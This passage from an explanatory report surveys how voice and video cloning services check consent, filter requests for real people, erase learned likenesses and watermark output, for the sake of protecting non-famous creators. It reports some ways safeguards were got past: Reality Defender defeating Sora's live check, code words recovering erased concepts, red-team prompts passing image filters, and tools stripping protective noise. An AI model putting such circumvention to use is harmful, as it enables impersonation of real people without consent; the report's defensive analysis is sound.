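The equivalent check for a face is a live selfie. Software compares a short video taken on the spot with the footage to be cloned and looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. This is the natural check for avatars, but it requires the company to handle face data, and it can reject people whose appearance has changed since the filming. It doesn't cover the voice, so a tool that copies both face and voice needs both checks. The main weakness is again that a convincing synthetic face could pass.

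An identity document adds a legal name. If it belongs to the person copied, the company can compare its photograph with the selfie, which adds only a little to the evidence that she agreed. If it belongs to the customer, it doesn't show that the person copied agreed, but a court can use it to identify the customer. That would help a creator, since most of her legal options fail when she can't identify the uploader. Customers could still use stolen or forged documents, or pay someone else to sign up.

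The burden on honest users is also greatest here. A journalist who publishes under a pseudonym would have to trust the company with her real name. Harvard researcher Fred Heiding told TIME that Western societies value anonymity but that it makes rules hard to enforce (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*).

### Two checks in one product

Alania-2, a Turkish text-to-speech system from the company PatientDesk AI, uses the weakest of these checks for one kind of clone and a live reading for another, according to its makers' paper, *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner et al., 2026).

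An instant clone needs 3 to 30 seconds of a person's speech. The only consent check is the customer's statement that the speaker has agreed, which PatientDesk AI stores with the voice.

To make a professional clone, the company behind Alania-2 adjusts its model to a speaker's voice using one to five minutes of speech. The speaker must also read a random Turkish sentence aloud in a web browser. The sentence is one of about three million combinations and expires after 15 minutes. Speech-recognition software must recognise the sentence, and the voice must match the uploaded recordings. The speaker separately consents to this biometric comparison. The company's service refuses to speak any sentence that is waiting to be read for a check, so a customer can't use Alania-2 to pass. The refusal doesn't apply to other companies' tools, and the paper reports no test of whether the check can tell a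 live voice from a synthetic one.

The voice comparison did well in a small test. Thirteen consenting speakers supplied 84 pairs of recordings by the same person and 2,460 pairs by different people. At the threshold the company chose, the software rejects 0.5 per cent of genuine readings and accepts 0.45 per cent of impostors, or about 11 of the 2,460 pairs. The 0.5 per cent must be an estimate rather than a count, because a single rejection among 84 pairs would be 1.2 per cent. Thirteen people form only 78 different pairings, so two speakers with similar voices could account for all 11 wrong acceptances. None of the 13 was described as trying to sound like another.

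An error rate of 0.45 per cent matters much less in a consent check than in a platform's search. The check compares one reading with one set of samples, so the rate stays the same however many customers the company has. A platform that searched for a voice among 1,000 enrolled people with the same error rate would find at least one false match about 99 per cent of the time.

The company also needs to keep less data than YouTube, which has to keep a template for as long as it searches for the person. PatientDesk AI computes the voice templates in memory, never stores them, and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training.

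The weakness is that professional clones are checked but instant clones are not. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, professional clones scored about 0.77 for similarity to the real speaker and instant clones about 0.65. That difference matters to listeners who know the voice, but someone who wants to use a small podcaster's voice in an advertisement aimed at strangers may not need the better copy. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that only the customer's word protects people from misuse of instant clones, and they plan to add live verification. They have already built the check, so extending it would mostly inconvenience customers who want to clone somebody who isn't present.

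### Consumer Reports' test

In March 2025 the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports assessed the six voice-cloning products listed in its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*. Its researchers tried to clone the voice of one of its employees from publicly available audio, and easily succeeded with four of the six, according to Brookman's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Justin Brookman*.

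| Product | Technical barrier to cloning without consent | Required more than a name or email address |
|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | Yes | Yes |
| Descript | Yes | No |
| ElevenLabs | No | Yes |
| Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT | No | No |

Four of the cloning tools relied on a ticked box or a similar declaration of consent, while Descript and Resemble AI made the customer speak a specific phrase before cloning a voice. IT Brew (2025) reported that Consumer Reports did not consider Descript's version secure either. Only Resemble AI combined a spoken phrase with a sign-up that asked for more than a name or email address. Brookman recommends a consent mechanism, such as a unique script, and collecting credit card details so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer.

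Consumer Reports chose free or cheap products that showed a range of practices, so its result of four out of six is not an estimate for the whole market. The test is especially relevant to mid-profile creators because it used the voice of an employee, who is not on any list of protected voices. According to Biometric Update, ElevenLabs said at the time that it already used a voice captcha, its name for the read-aloud check, and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. Neither safeguard stopped the researchers, presumably because the captcha applied only to professional clones and the blocklist only to public figures.

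Of the four companies without a barrier, Lovo is now in bankruptcy, and Meta bought the one behind PlayHT in 2025. Speechify has added steps to its cloning process, but they may not make it safer. Customers of its Studio product now see a script to read aloud, a name field and a checkbox. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, alleges that Speechify verifies none of the three. The testers cloned the voices of one public figure and one person who was not, and Speechify blocked neither. These are an advocacy group's allegations, but they come from direct tests of the product.

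The complaint argues that an unchecked script is deceptive in itself because customers will assume the company is verifying consent. This seems the weaker of its two arguments, since a dishonest customer knows whether he has permission and the person he copies never sees the script. Its other argument is that the practice is unfair under the FTC Act because it seriously harms people who cannot avoid it, which fits the position of a copied creator much better. After the FTC cancelled its order against the review-writing tool Rytr, a state attorney general may be more willing than the FTC to pursue the unfairness argument.

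### What companies currently require

The rules differ as much between two products of one company as between companies.

| Product | What the customer must provide | What the company verifies |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, cloning in general | Consent from the speaker, which the customer is responsible for obtaining | Whether the voice is on its list of celebrity and other "high risk" voices |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | A reading aloud, or documents | The reading or the documents |
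| Alania-2, instant clone | A statement that the speaker agreed | Nothing more |
| Alania-2, professional clone | A live reading of a random sentence | The words and the voice |
| Speechify Studio | A reading, a name and a ticked box | Nothing, according to the Consumer Federation of America |

ElevenLabs' safety policy requires explicit consent but doesn't specify how the company confirms it, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. In the version captured in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* on 30 September 2026, ElevenLabs promises to block celebrity and other high-risk voices. ElevenLabs' developer page *Verify PVC verification captcha* describes the recorded reading, but only for professional clones. Speechify's terms also prohibit deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent. These companies' terms all forbid copying a creator without permission, so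 a customer who compared only the terms would miss the differences that matter to her.

Companies that sell avatars have tended to ask for more proof of consent. HeyGen and Synthesia, two of the best known, have required the person in the footage to record a consent statement on camera before the company builds a custom avatar.

### Sora's likeness permissions

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched on 30 September 2025, gave ordinary people more control over their likeness than any of these voice products. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) described how users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves while following a series of instructions. The app scanned the user's face and checked for a live person. OpenAI called the result a cameo, and later a character. Because the same recording supplied both the likeness and the proof of consent, the company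 didn't have to match a live person against older footage.

The owner of a Sora cameo chose who could use it and was notified when someone did. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), owners could also see every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete those videos or withdraw permission at any time. An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the feature was fully opt-in.

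OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists safeguards meant to protect people who had not opted in: a block on videos of real people without a cameo, restrictions on uploaded images of photorealistic people, and a ban on all uploaded video. The upload rules were probably the most useful to a blogger like Emily Schuman, because a model is unlikely to reproduce her face from her name alone but can copy it from a selfie.

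The system had failures at launch. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours for every person it tried to impersonate, Ostrovsky reported. Users also made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, probably because the model had learned his face during training and didn't need a cameo to reproduce it. Cranston obtained a joint statement from OpenAI, his union and two large talent agencies on 20 October 2025, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). A mid-profile creator is less exposed to this failure because the model's training data probably includes less of her, but she couldn't have brought those organizations together to respond.

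By 23 March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed its rule on photographs. Users could upload pictures of family and friends once they attested that the people shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos than to those with characters, and it always added a watermark when users shared them. But the first protection for a person who had never used Sora was now a stranger's declaration that she had consented. Although the app should have rejected Schuman's selfie under the launch rules, her copier could have uploaded it under the March rules by falsely declaring her consent, and the filters might not have blocked a video of a woman holding a vial.

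The new rule had little time to show its effects. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it was shutting Sora down, AP (2026) reported. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date outside developers would lose access to the model. OpenAI said it would permanently delete users' data after any final export period. Neither OpenAI nor a cameo's owner can withdraw videos that users had already downloaded.

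### What the person agreed to

A live check can establish that the right person was present, but it is much worse at establishing what she thought she was agreeing to. Having her read a random sentence proves that the recording is recent, but the sentence may not mention cloning. A fixed consent statement does mention it, but the recording could be old. A company could combine the two by having the speaker read a statement that names the customer, the purpose and an end date, followed by a few random words. The recording would also help to show whether the customer had followed the NO FAKES bill's rules for licences.

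In the Sony AI paper *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue that a single yes or no is too coarse for creative work. A person who lets a company train a model on her work has no direct way to control what people later make with it. They therefore propose checking consent each time somebody uses the tool. The person sets conditions in advance, and software compares each request with them and by default refuses anything she hasn't allowed. Their worked example concerns music, but they mention likeness as another use.

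Molly Tranchin's dispute with the underwear company EBY shows what such a system could catch. If she had allowed promotional videos but no nudity, the software could have detected the nudity in the edit she complains of and refused to make it. It would be less effective against a video that she approved for Instagram and the brand then ran on television, because the generator can't track where a file goes after download. The software would have to rely on the customer's statement of the intended use, which has the same weakness as the ticked box.

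A consent check also protects people only from a company's customers, not from the company itself. Paul Lehrman, who says he thought his recordings were for academic research, would probably have read a consent sentence aloud if Lovo had asked him to. An honest description of the recordings' purpose would have protected him, but Lovo, the company accused of misleading him, would have had to write it.

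Withdrawing consent raises a similar problem. On Sora, the person copied held the account, so she could end the permission herself. With a professional voice clone, the customer usually holds the account, and the speaker may have no login. Alania-2's makers describe how long they keep recordings but not how a speaker could have a finished clone removed. In the EU, a person who consented to the use of her data can normally withdraw that consent at any time, which can be hard on an honest customer. An employer that paid for an avatar of its presenter and used it in 200 training videos would have to replace the avatar if she left and withdrew her consent. A fixed end date is fairer to both, because the employer can plan for it.

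### Editing real footage

A consent check has to happen when a tool starts to copy somebody, and some edits have no obvious point where copying starts. People use lip-sync software to dub films, translate lectures and correct a mispronounced name. A company may treat this as ordinary video editing and ask only whether the customer has the right to use the clip. The person on screen often doesn't own the clip, so the customer may have that right without the person's consent.

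A live selfie check for everyone on screen would have stopped the edits of Ashley Hetherington's video if the copier's tool had required one. The same requirement would make it impossible to dub a documentary with 40 speakers, some of them dead. A narrower rule could exempt translations by requiring the check only when the new words differ in meaning from the original ones. Software can compare two transcripts reasonably well, but a customer correcting a wrong date would need a selfie from the speaker.

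A voice check wouldn't fill the gap either, because a copier who uses a stock voice doesn't need to clone anyone. Face swaps like the one done to Paige Davis are even harder to check. The new face belongs to an invented woman, so there is nobody to ask for consent. To protect Davis, whose face the tool removes, a check would have to cover the person in the original footage as well as the new face.

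### Services that don't check

People who want to clone a creator can always look for a tool with weaker consent checks. The platform that cloned Olga Loiek had none, and a customer turned away by Descript and Resemble AI could have tried the four other inexpensive products in Consumer Reports' test. Open-weight models let people make clones without any company's involvement. PatientDesk AI has kept Alania-2's consent check in place by not releasing the model's weights, but the larger model that generated most of Alania-2's training speech is public and can also clone voices.

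A consent check does much less to stop an organised copier than a careless one. The operators of the Stolen Faces network had reason to find a tool that worked and keep using it. An agency like the one Skaind blamed for its copy of Arielle Lorre has clients and invoices, and probably uses whatever well-known tool its staff already pay for. If that tool had required the woman in the footage to appear on camera, somebody at the agency would have had to find out who she was.

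## Refusing to generate real people

A company that runs an AI generator does not need to ask anyone for proof of consent before blocking a request to copy a real person. It can block the request based on the customer's prompt, their uploads or the model's output.

### Where a request can fail

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks at three points. A language model first reads each request and refuses it if it breaks OpenAI's policies. A second model, which also processes images, then checks any uploaded image together with the text, because a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can combine into a malicious edit. The second model also checks the finished image before the user sees it.

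OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. With one of the product's two models, 1.09 per cent got a forbidden image past every check. That figure overstates how well the filters work, because 77 per cent of the prompts led to harmless images anyway. Of the rest, about one in 21 succeeded. OpenAI gives no separate figure for "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people". It counts them in a leftover category with religious satire and jailbreaks, where about one in 16 succeeded.

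These filters look for bad content, and a fake endorsement may not look bad. A picture of Emily Schuman holding up a vial can't be told apart from an ordinary advertisement without information that she is real and never agreed to it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that software that recognises synthetic images usually cannot establish permission. A company that wants to protect people it has never heard of therefore needs a cruder rule, based on who or what is in the picture.

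### Name filters

A name filter compares the request with a list of names or uses a language model to judge whether the customer is describing a particular person. The language model is better at catching misspelled names and descriptions such as "the woman who hosts that wedding podcast", but only if it can identify the host.

In October 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked six generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. Grok refused none of them and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). ChatGPT drew about half, and Sora refused anyone who had not set up a cameo. Google's Gemini, previously one of the stricter tools, had just begun to allow realistic pictures of several public figures. The trend toward looser limits does not seem to have reversed. Ahmed and Doyle (2026)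 retested six image generators on fake election images in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* and found real improvement at only one company.

The most useful result for mid-profile creators was that Grok and Meta AI both got Zohran Mamdani's face wrong when they tried to draw him in 2025, while he was a candidate for mayor of New York. A model that could not draw Mamdani from his name was unlikely to manage a lifestyle blogger, so blocking the blogger's name would have achieved little. An impersonator can upload her picture instead. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) already described a model that could take images as inputs and transform them.

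Names are also ambiguous, so a block on the radio host David Greene would catch a British film director of the same name. Usernames avoid this problem because each belongs to only one account, but in July 2026 Meta used them to make copying people easier. Its new image generator, Muse Image, let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture, whether or not they were famous, as Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported.

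### The Seedance case

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, opened its video model Seedance 2.0 for testing on Saturday 7 February 2026. Two days later, Pan Tianhong, a popular video creator and founder of the technology outlet MediaStorm, posted a video about what it could do. He had uploaded a photograph of his face but no recording of his voice, and the model gave him a voice nearly identical to his own, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* adds that the model recreated his office and showed him from behind.

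Pan tested only himself, and "nearly identical" is a judgement by ear. But the office is hard to dismiss as a lucky guess, because a face gives some clues to a voice, such as the speaker's sex and rough age, and none to the room where he works. The most likely explanation is that Pan's videos were in the training data and his photograph prompted the model to reproduce what it had learned alongside his face.

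ByteDance responded the same day. The operators of Jimeng, the app through which Chinese users reached the model, said they would no longer accept realistic photographs or videos of people as reference material. Jimeng and another ByteDance app, Doubao, also began to require users to record their own face and voice before making an avatar. Sixth Tone describes a narrower block, on celebrity faces, but the operators' statement supports the wider version. The difference matters to someone like Schuman, whose selfie would be allowed by a celebrity filter but blocked by a ban on real people.

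Later documentation for outside developers also describes limits on using real people's likenesses. According to APIYI, which resells access to the models, neither Seedance 2.0 nor its successor 2.5 accepts a realistic picture of a real person until that person passes a live check. *Unlock Seedance 2.0 Real Human Video Generation*, from Comfy, a company that makes software for building AI workflows, explains that the customer receives a link, which the person opens on a phone to complete the check in under 30 seconds. ByteDance then keeps a group of approved material for that person. APIYI says any photograph or video the customer later adds to the group must show the same face, so an actor doesn't have to repeat the check for each costume.

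The rule can also affect invented people. APIYI warns that ByteDance's software may mistake a realistic AI-generated face for a real one, in which case the customer has to register the face before using it.

The position is less clear for ordinary consumers. When ByteDance brought Seedance 2.0 to its video editor CapCut, it blocked videos made from pictures of real faces, but only "in this initial rollout", according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026), published in July, does not list the block among the new model's safeguards, and says CapCut enforces its ban on unauthorised likenesses through prompt blocking, moderation and user reports. For intellectual property, CapCut develops dedicated blocking technology with rights holders. The face block may well still be in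 place, but CapCut reportedly has 736 million monthly mobile users, according to The Batch's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, and a copied creator needs to know whether the block still applies.

In August ByteDance added further safeguards to Seedance after a copyright dispute with the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big film studios (TechNode, *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute*, 2026). Pan got his change by alarming millions of viewers, but a creator with 5,000 followers has neither a trade body nor an audience that large.

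### Registers of people

A ban on real-person uploads requires software that can detect whether a picture shows a real person, though it doesn't have to identify them. With a register, the company also has to check who is shown, by comparing each upload, and ideally each finished video, with the faces or voices of the registered people.

An opt-out register lists people who have objected to being copied. OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT's image tool in March 2025. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote that the company did not want to be "the arbiters of who is 'important enough'", according to BGR. A register seems to suit a mid-profile creator better than a celebrity list, since she can join without anyone judging whether she is important enough. But OpenAI offered the opt-out to anyone "who can be depicted by our models", a phrase that fits people the model can draw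 from a name. It is unclear whether opting out would stop a stranger from uploading her selfie.

Meta's Muse Image included everyone with a public account by default. Meta didn't notify people when someone generated a picture of them, so a creator could opt out only if she had heard of the feature. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, and the talent agency CAA demanded that Meta ask for consent first. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after launching it, and conceded that it had "missed the mark".

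People have to opt out company by company. Hutiri and colleagues argue that rights holders cannot opt out of every AI system, and that keeping up with new ones is a particular burden for individual creators. They write mainly about creative work, but their argument applies at least as strongly to faces. To opt out of 30 companies' generators, a reporter would have to give her face to all 30, and each would have to store a template of it for as long as the protection lasted.

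A register that protects more people also wrongly blocks more people who aren't on it. At one false match per million comparisons, a register of 10,000 celebrities would block about 1 per cent of uploads that show somebody else, and a register of a million people would block most of them. YouTube asks the enrolled person to check each match, but a generator has to respond within seconds, which leaves no time for that check, so a false match becomes a refusal. Even a very strict matching threshold would not help the identical twin of somebody who has opted out.

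With an opt-in register, the generator refuses all real faces by default and allows only those of people who have agreed. ByteDance's developer service works this way, as did Sora's cameos until OpenAI closed the app. The software compares an upload only with the person the customer names, so a larger register doesn't make false matches more likely.

| | Opt-out register | Opt-in register | Ban on real-person uploads |
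|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | People who know about it and sign up | Everyone who has not agreed | Everyone |
| Whose biometrics the company keeps | Those of people who don't want to be copied | Those of people who do | Nobody's |
| Legitimate use lost | Little, apart from look-alikes | Pictures of the dead, of crowds, and of politicians in satire | The same, plus customers' own faces |
| What gets past it | Anyone not on the register; heavily altered faces | A faked live check; a real face that the software takes for artificial | A real face that the software takes for artificial |

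For somebody who isn't famous, the opt-in register is clearly better than the opt-out one, because it protects her before she has heard of the tool. The people who give up some privacy are also the ones who get something in return. The opt-in register is slightly less secure than a ban, but it lets customers use their own faces, which is probably what most of them want. A ban is also hard to sustain commercially. OpenAI relaxed Sora's within six months.

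The main drawback of both is that they would block ordinary editing, such as restoring photographs of dead grandparents, removing strangers from holiday pictures and dubbing interviews into other languages. A company could limit the damage by refusing only requests that make a real person speak, move or do something new, or that put another face on that person's body. This rule would block the selfie of Schuman but allow the restored photographs. Dubbing would still need an exception, and so would satire, since a politician is unlikely to do a live check for a cartoonist.

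A ban on generating real people is hard to apply to voices, because nearly every recording that a customer uploads to a cloning tool contains a real voice. Such a ban would amount to a ban on cloning, so voice companies are left with registers and consent checks.

### People the model has already learned

Refusing uploads doesn't protect someone the model can reproduce without one, as Bryan Cranston found on Sora. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), Sahil Verma and colleagues compared how often a person or art style appeared in the training data with how well image models imitated it, and estimated that imitation began at a few hundred images. A court reporter probably appears in fewer than that. An influencer who has posted a captioned portrait every day for five years could appear in many more, if the developer collected her posts. The estimate is for older image models,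 and Pan's experience suggests that video models also learn voices and rooms.

A developer can leave people out of the training data, and OpenAI says it filters that data to reduce personal information. The alternative is to train a finished model to stop reproducing someone, which researchers call unlearning. For voices, the best demonstration is *Do Not Mimic My Voice* by Kim and colleagues (2025). They first retrained a speech model that can clone a voice from a short sample, leaving out the recordings of the chosen speakers. This made little difference, because the model could copy voices that were not in its training data. They then trained it to respond to samples of those speakers with a randomly varying voice. The clones stopped resembling the speakers, and the model remained nearly as good at cloning everyone else. A cruder method, penalising the model for reproducing the chosen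 voices, also made it worse at cloning others.

Unlearning of this kind is an opt-out register built into the model. Each person has to supply recordings, and the developer has to train the model again. The experiment covered a small group of speakers, so it provides little evidence of what would happen with 100,000. Kato's work on Japanese voice actors raises a concern about scale because many trained voices are hard to tell apart. A model trained to forget one podcaster might also fail to generate speech properly for a stranger who sounded like her.

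Work on removing faces from image models has concentrated on people's names. SPEED, a method that Ouxiang Li and colleagues published in 2025, can remove 100 concepts from an image model in about five seconds. A common test for such methods starts with 200 celebrities whom the model draws well. Researchers erase 100 of them, then use celebrity-recognition software to check that the model no longer draws those faces but still draws the other 100. Earlier methods often damaged the model's ability to draw the second group when they erased many people at once.

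The test only works for people whom the model can draw and the software can recognise, which excludes mid-profile creators. Erasing a creator's name also changes only how the model responds to that name, so it can still work just as well from her photograph. Even then, the erasure is not always complete. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Minh Pham and colleagues recovered supposedly erased concepts without changing the model. They used a few example pictures to find a new code word that made the model generate each concept.

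### Open-weight models and add-ons

Name filters, upload checks and registers don't restrict someone who runs an open-weight model. Unlearning remains in the model, but the user can undo it by retraining the model on the person's likeness.

The usual way to make an image model reliably draw one person is an add-on, a small file that adjusts the model. Anyone with some pictures of the person and an ordinary gaming computer can make one and share it. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people on two sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96 per cent of the models, and many of the descriptions signalled a sexual purpose.

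The subjects included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. This is strong evidence that people who aren't famous need protection from generators, because somebody had to choose each person, collect their pictures and build a file that is useful only for copying their likeness. The count relied on how uploaders described their files, so it would have missed any add-on with an uninformative name.

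The count also predates a rule change. Civitai, which hosted most of the models, had allowed models of real people as long as they were not for sexual images, but banned them altogether in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, which forbade nonconsensual sexual content but had no blanket ban on models of real people. It is unclear how many are in circulation now, since users can also trade the files privately.

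If the NO FAKES bill passed, anyone who shared an add-on for generating one Instagram user could be liable, because the add-on is plainly designed to copy a specific person.

The hosts' bans make casual copying harder, because most people would rather download an add-on than make one, but the bans don't stop someone who makes their own. Hawkins and colleagues found that making one can take only 20 pictures and 15 minutes. Paige Davis spent longer than that on the form that finally got one video removed.

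## Protective noise, watermarks and labels

Nobody can recall open-weight models once people have downloaded them, but a creator can try to spoil the pictures that a copier feeds into them. Protective noise is a set of small changes she makes to a photograph, video or recording before posting it, meant to make a generator that uses the file produce a bad copy. A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator's maker adds to the output, which doesn't prevent copying but lets software later tell where the file came from.

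### How protective noise works

In most image and video generators, a part of the model called the encoder first turns the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, and the rest of the model works from that list instead of the pixels. Small changes to the right pixels can alter the list a great deal while the picture looks almost the same to a person.

Protection software adds noise to a picture to change how an AI model encodes it. If *x* is the picture, *δ* the noise and *E* the model's encoder, the software searches for the *δ* that puts *E*(*x* + *δ*) as far as possible from *E*(*x*) without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. It repeatedly calculates which way to nudge each pixel to increase the distance, then nudges it. Noise in a recording can work the same way, by pushing the cloning software's numerical description of the voice towards a different speaker.

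Video is harder to protect than a photograph. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that noise calculated separately for each frame stopped working after the first few frames. Because a video encoder merges several frames into each set of numbers, information from neighbouring frames restored the picture. The researchers therefore calculated a nine-frame pattern for each person from 15 clips and repeated it throughout any video. A creator could calculate such a pattern once, on a single high-end graphics card, and add it to every video she posts afterwards.

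Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *LETHE*, protect single photographs by disturbing a later step. When a generator animates a photograph, it divides the picture into *N* patches and describes the appearance of each with a list of numbers, *v*. Each part of a new frame then receives a weighted average of those lists:

*o* = *α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*v*ₙ

The weights *α* are never negative and add up to 1. A part of the frame that shows a cheek gives most of its weight to the cheek patches. But if every patch had the same *v*, every part of the frame would receive the same information whatever the weights, and the model could not distinguish a cheek from a curtain. The noise in LETHE pushes the *v* lists closer together and makes the new frames rely on them more heavily. To test the effect of similar lists, the researchers directly shrank the differences between them inside a model. A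 20 per cent reduction visibly damaged the face, and 30 per cent left blocks of colour with no recognisable person.

### Two tests from 2026

Both studies measured success by using ArcFace, a face recognition program, to compare the face in the generated video with the real person's. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and strangers usually score close to 0.

| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
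|---|---|---|
| What they protected | Videos | Single photographs |
| People in the test | 60, from three collections of face videos | 700, half from a celebrity collection and half from videos of people doing everyday activities |
| Generators attacked | LTX-2.3, and Wan2.2 on one collection | Wan2.1 and CogVideoX, then four others |
| Score without noise | 0.60 to 0.63 on LTX-2.3 | 0.57 to 0.82 on the two main models |
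| Score with noise | 0.08 to 0.16 when the copier retrained the model on the person's videos; 0.13 to 0.28 when the copier animated one frame | 0.25 to 0.43 |

Users of ArcFace often take a score above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 to mean that two faces belong to the same person. By that standard, the video noise made the face hard to recognise, while the photograph noise left some faces near the borderline. The video noise also badly degraded the picture, lowering the image quality score from 0.91 to 0.40 on Wan2.1 and the celebrity photographs. A seller would have little use for an advertisement of that quality.

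A copier rarely has the creator's original file and instead downloads a version that the platform has compressed. Huang and colleagues report no test of protection after this kind of compression. The "temporal compression" they discuss is the merging of frames inside the generator. They did blur the protected videos across neighbouring frames, as a copier might do to remove the noise, and the score after retraining stayed between 0.10 and 0.14. Noise calculated for one video at a time gave stronger protection at first, with a score of 0.001, but the same blurring raised the score to about 0.5.

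Li and colleagues tested file compression by saving the protected photographs as JPEG files at quality 70, a fairly ordinary setting. The noise remained highly effective, though they plot the result without stating a score. They also ran the photographs through two tools designed to strip protective noise, which raised the score from 0.43 to about 0.56. Unprotected photographs scored about 0.80, so the tools reversed roughly a third of the noise's effect. These results are fairly encouraging for photographs on Instagram, but they provide little evidence about TikTok videos, because video compression also discards detail by comparing frames.

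Protective noise also degrades the creator's own videos. Huang and colleagues call their noise imperceptible, but videos treated with it scored 83 to 85 on VMAF, Netflix's measure of how close a video looks to the original. Unaltered videos scored about 100, and videos with random noise of the same strength scored 93 or 94. Video engineers commonly treat a gap of about six points as noticeable, so a beauty influencer might well object to the noise.

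### What the noise leaves exposed

Protective noise does not help pictures that are already online, such as Emily Schuman's selfie. The retraining test used only protected videos, but someone copying an established influencer could train on her older, unprotected ones.

The video noise does not protect the soundtrack either, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A copier could clone the voice from a protected video and put it over older footage.

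Noise also works best against the model it was calculated for. Huang and colleagues had full access to the encoder of the generator they were trying to defeat. Li and colleagues calculated noise on Wan2.1, and it lowered the scores by about 40 per cent on two models with the same design, but lowered the face score by only about 30 per cent on two with different designs. Neither study tested its noise on a closed commercial service or on a model built for talking avatars. *LPM 1.0* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an avatar model that animates a character in real time from a main image and several further reference pictures, so a copier could mix protected and unprotected photographs.

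Neither study tested lip-sync edits or face swaps, which is the largest gap for creators. In a lip-sync edit like the one of Ashley Hetherington, the noise might spoil only the mouth. Jia and colleagues mention DeepProtect, a defence aimed at face swaps, but warn that such results hold only for the models and processing steps researchers have tested. Creators also cannot update the noise in a file someone has already downloaded, so a better generator next year may be able to use this year's protected video.

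Li and colleagues found that the noise protected everyday videos nearly as well as celebrity videos, which make up two of the five test collections. The video noise was weaker on the most varied collection, which covers speakers of 15 languages. When the copier animated a single frame, the face scored 0.28 in that collection and 0.14 in the celebrity collection (a higher score means weaker protection). Mid-profile creators can therefore expect somewhat less protection than in the best results.

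### How a generator marks its output

The simplest kind of watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to a finished image using a secret key. Detection software with the key then checks whether the pattern is stronger than chance would explain. Other methods build the pattern into the random noise that many generators start from, so it spreads through the whole image. A company that runs a generator can watermark everything its customers make, but someone running an open-weight model can skip this step.

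Watermarks survive some kinds of processing much better than others. Jia and colleagues compare methods on a shared test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand unmarked images. VINE-R's mark was still readable in 99.8 per cent of images after another model had redrawn them, in 93 per cent after edits to the whole picture, and in 36 per cent after the images were turned into video. This last weakness matters for impersonation because animating a still is an easy way to make a fake endorsement. Stronger marks also tend to be more visible. StegaStamp, which was designed to survive printing and re-photographing, changes the picture considerably more than VINE-R does.

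A signed origin record is a separate history attached to a picture or video file. The best-known version is Content Credentials, which follows an open standard called C2PA. The software that makes or edits the file lists what it did, computes a short code from the file's contents, and signs both with a private key that only the software's maker holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the file has changed since it was signed, the code no longer matches.

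| | Watermark | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | In the pixels or the sound | In data attached to the file |
| Who can read it | Whoever has access to the company's reader | Anyone with software for the standard |
| What it can state | Often only which service made the file | The tool, the date and a list of edits |
| After a platform re-encodes the file | Often survives | Lost unless the platform copies it across |
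| After a screenshot or screen recording | Sometimes survives | Lost |

The two work best together, because a surviving watermark can lead back to a stored copy of the lost record.

### What a mark cannot show

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 reported videos, of which 500 are fake. Copiers made 300 of the fakes with tools that add a watermark, and the watermark survives in 70 per cent of those, so a watermark detector finds 210 fakes. That leaves 290 unmarked fakes among 500 genuine videos, so 37 per cent of the unmarked videos are still fake. If every copier switched to a tool that adds no watermark, the figure would be 50 per cent, and checking for one would not help the reviewer.

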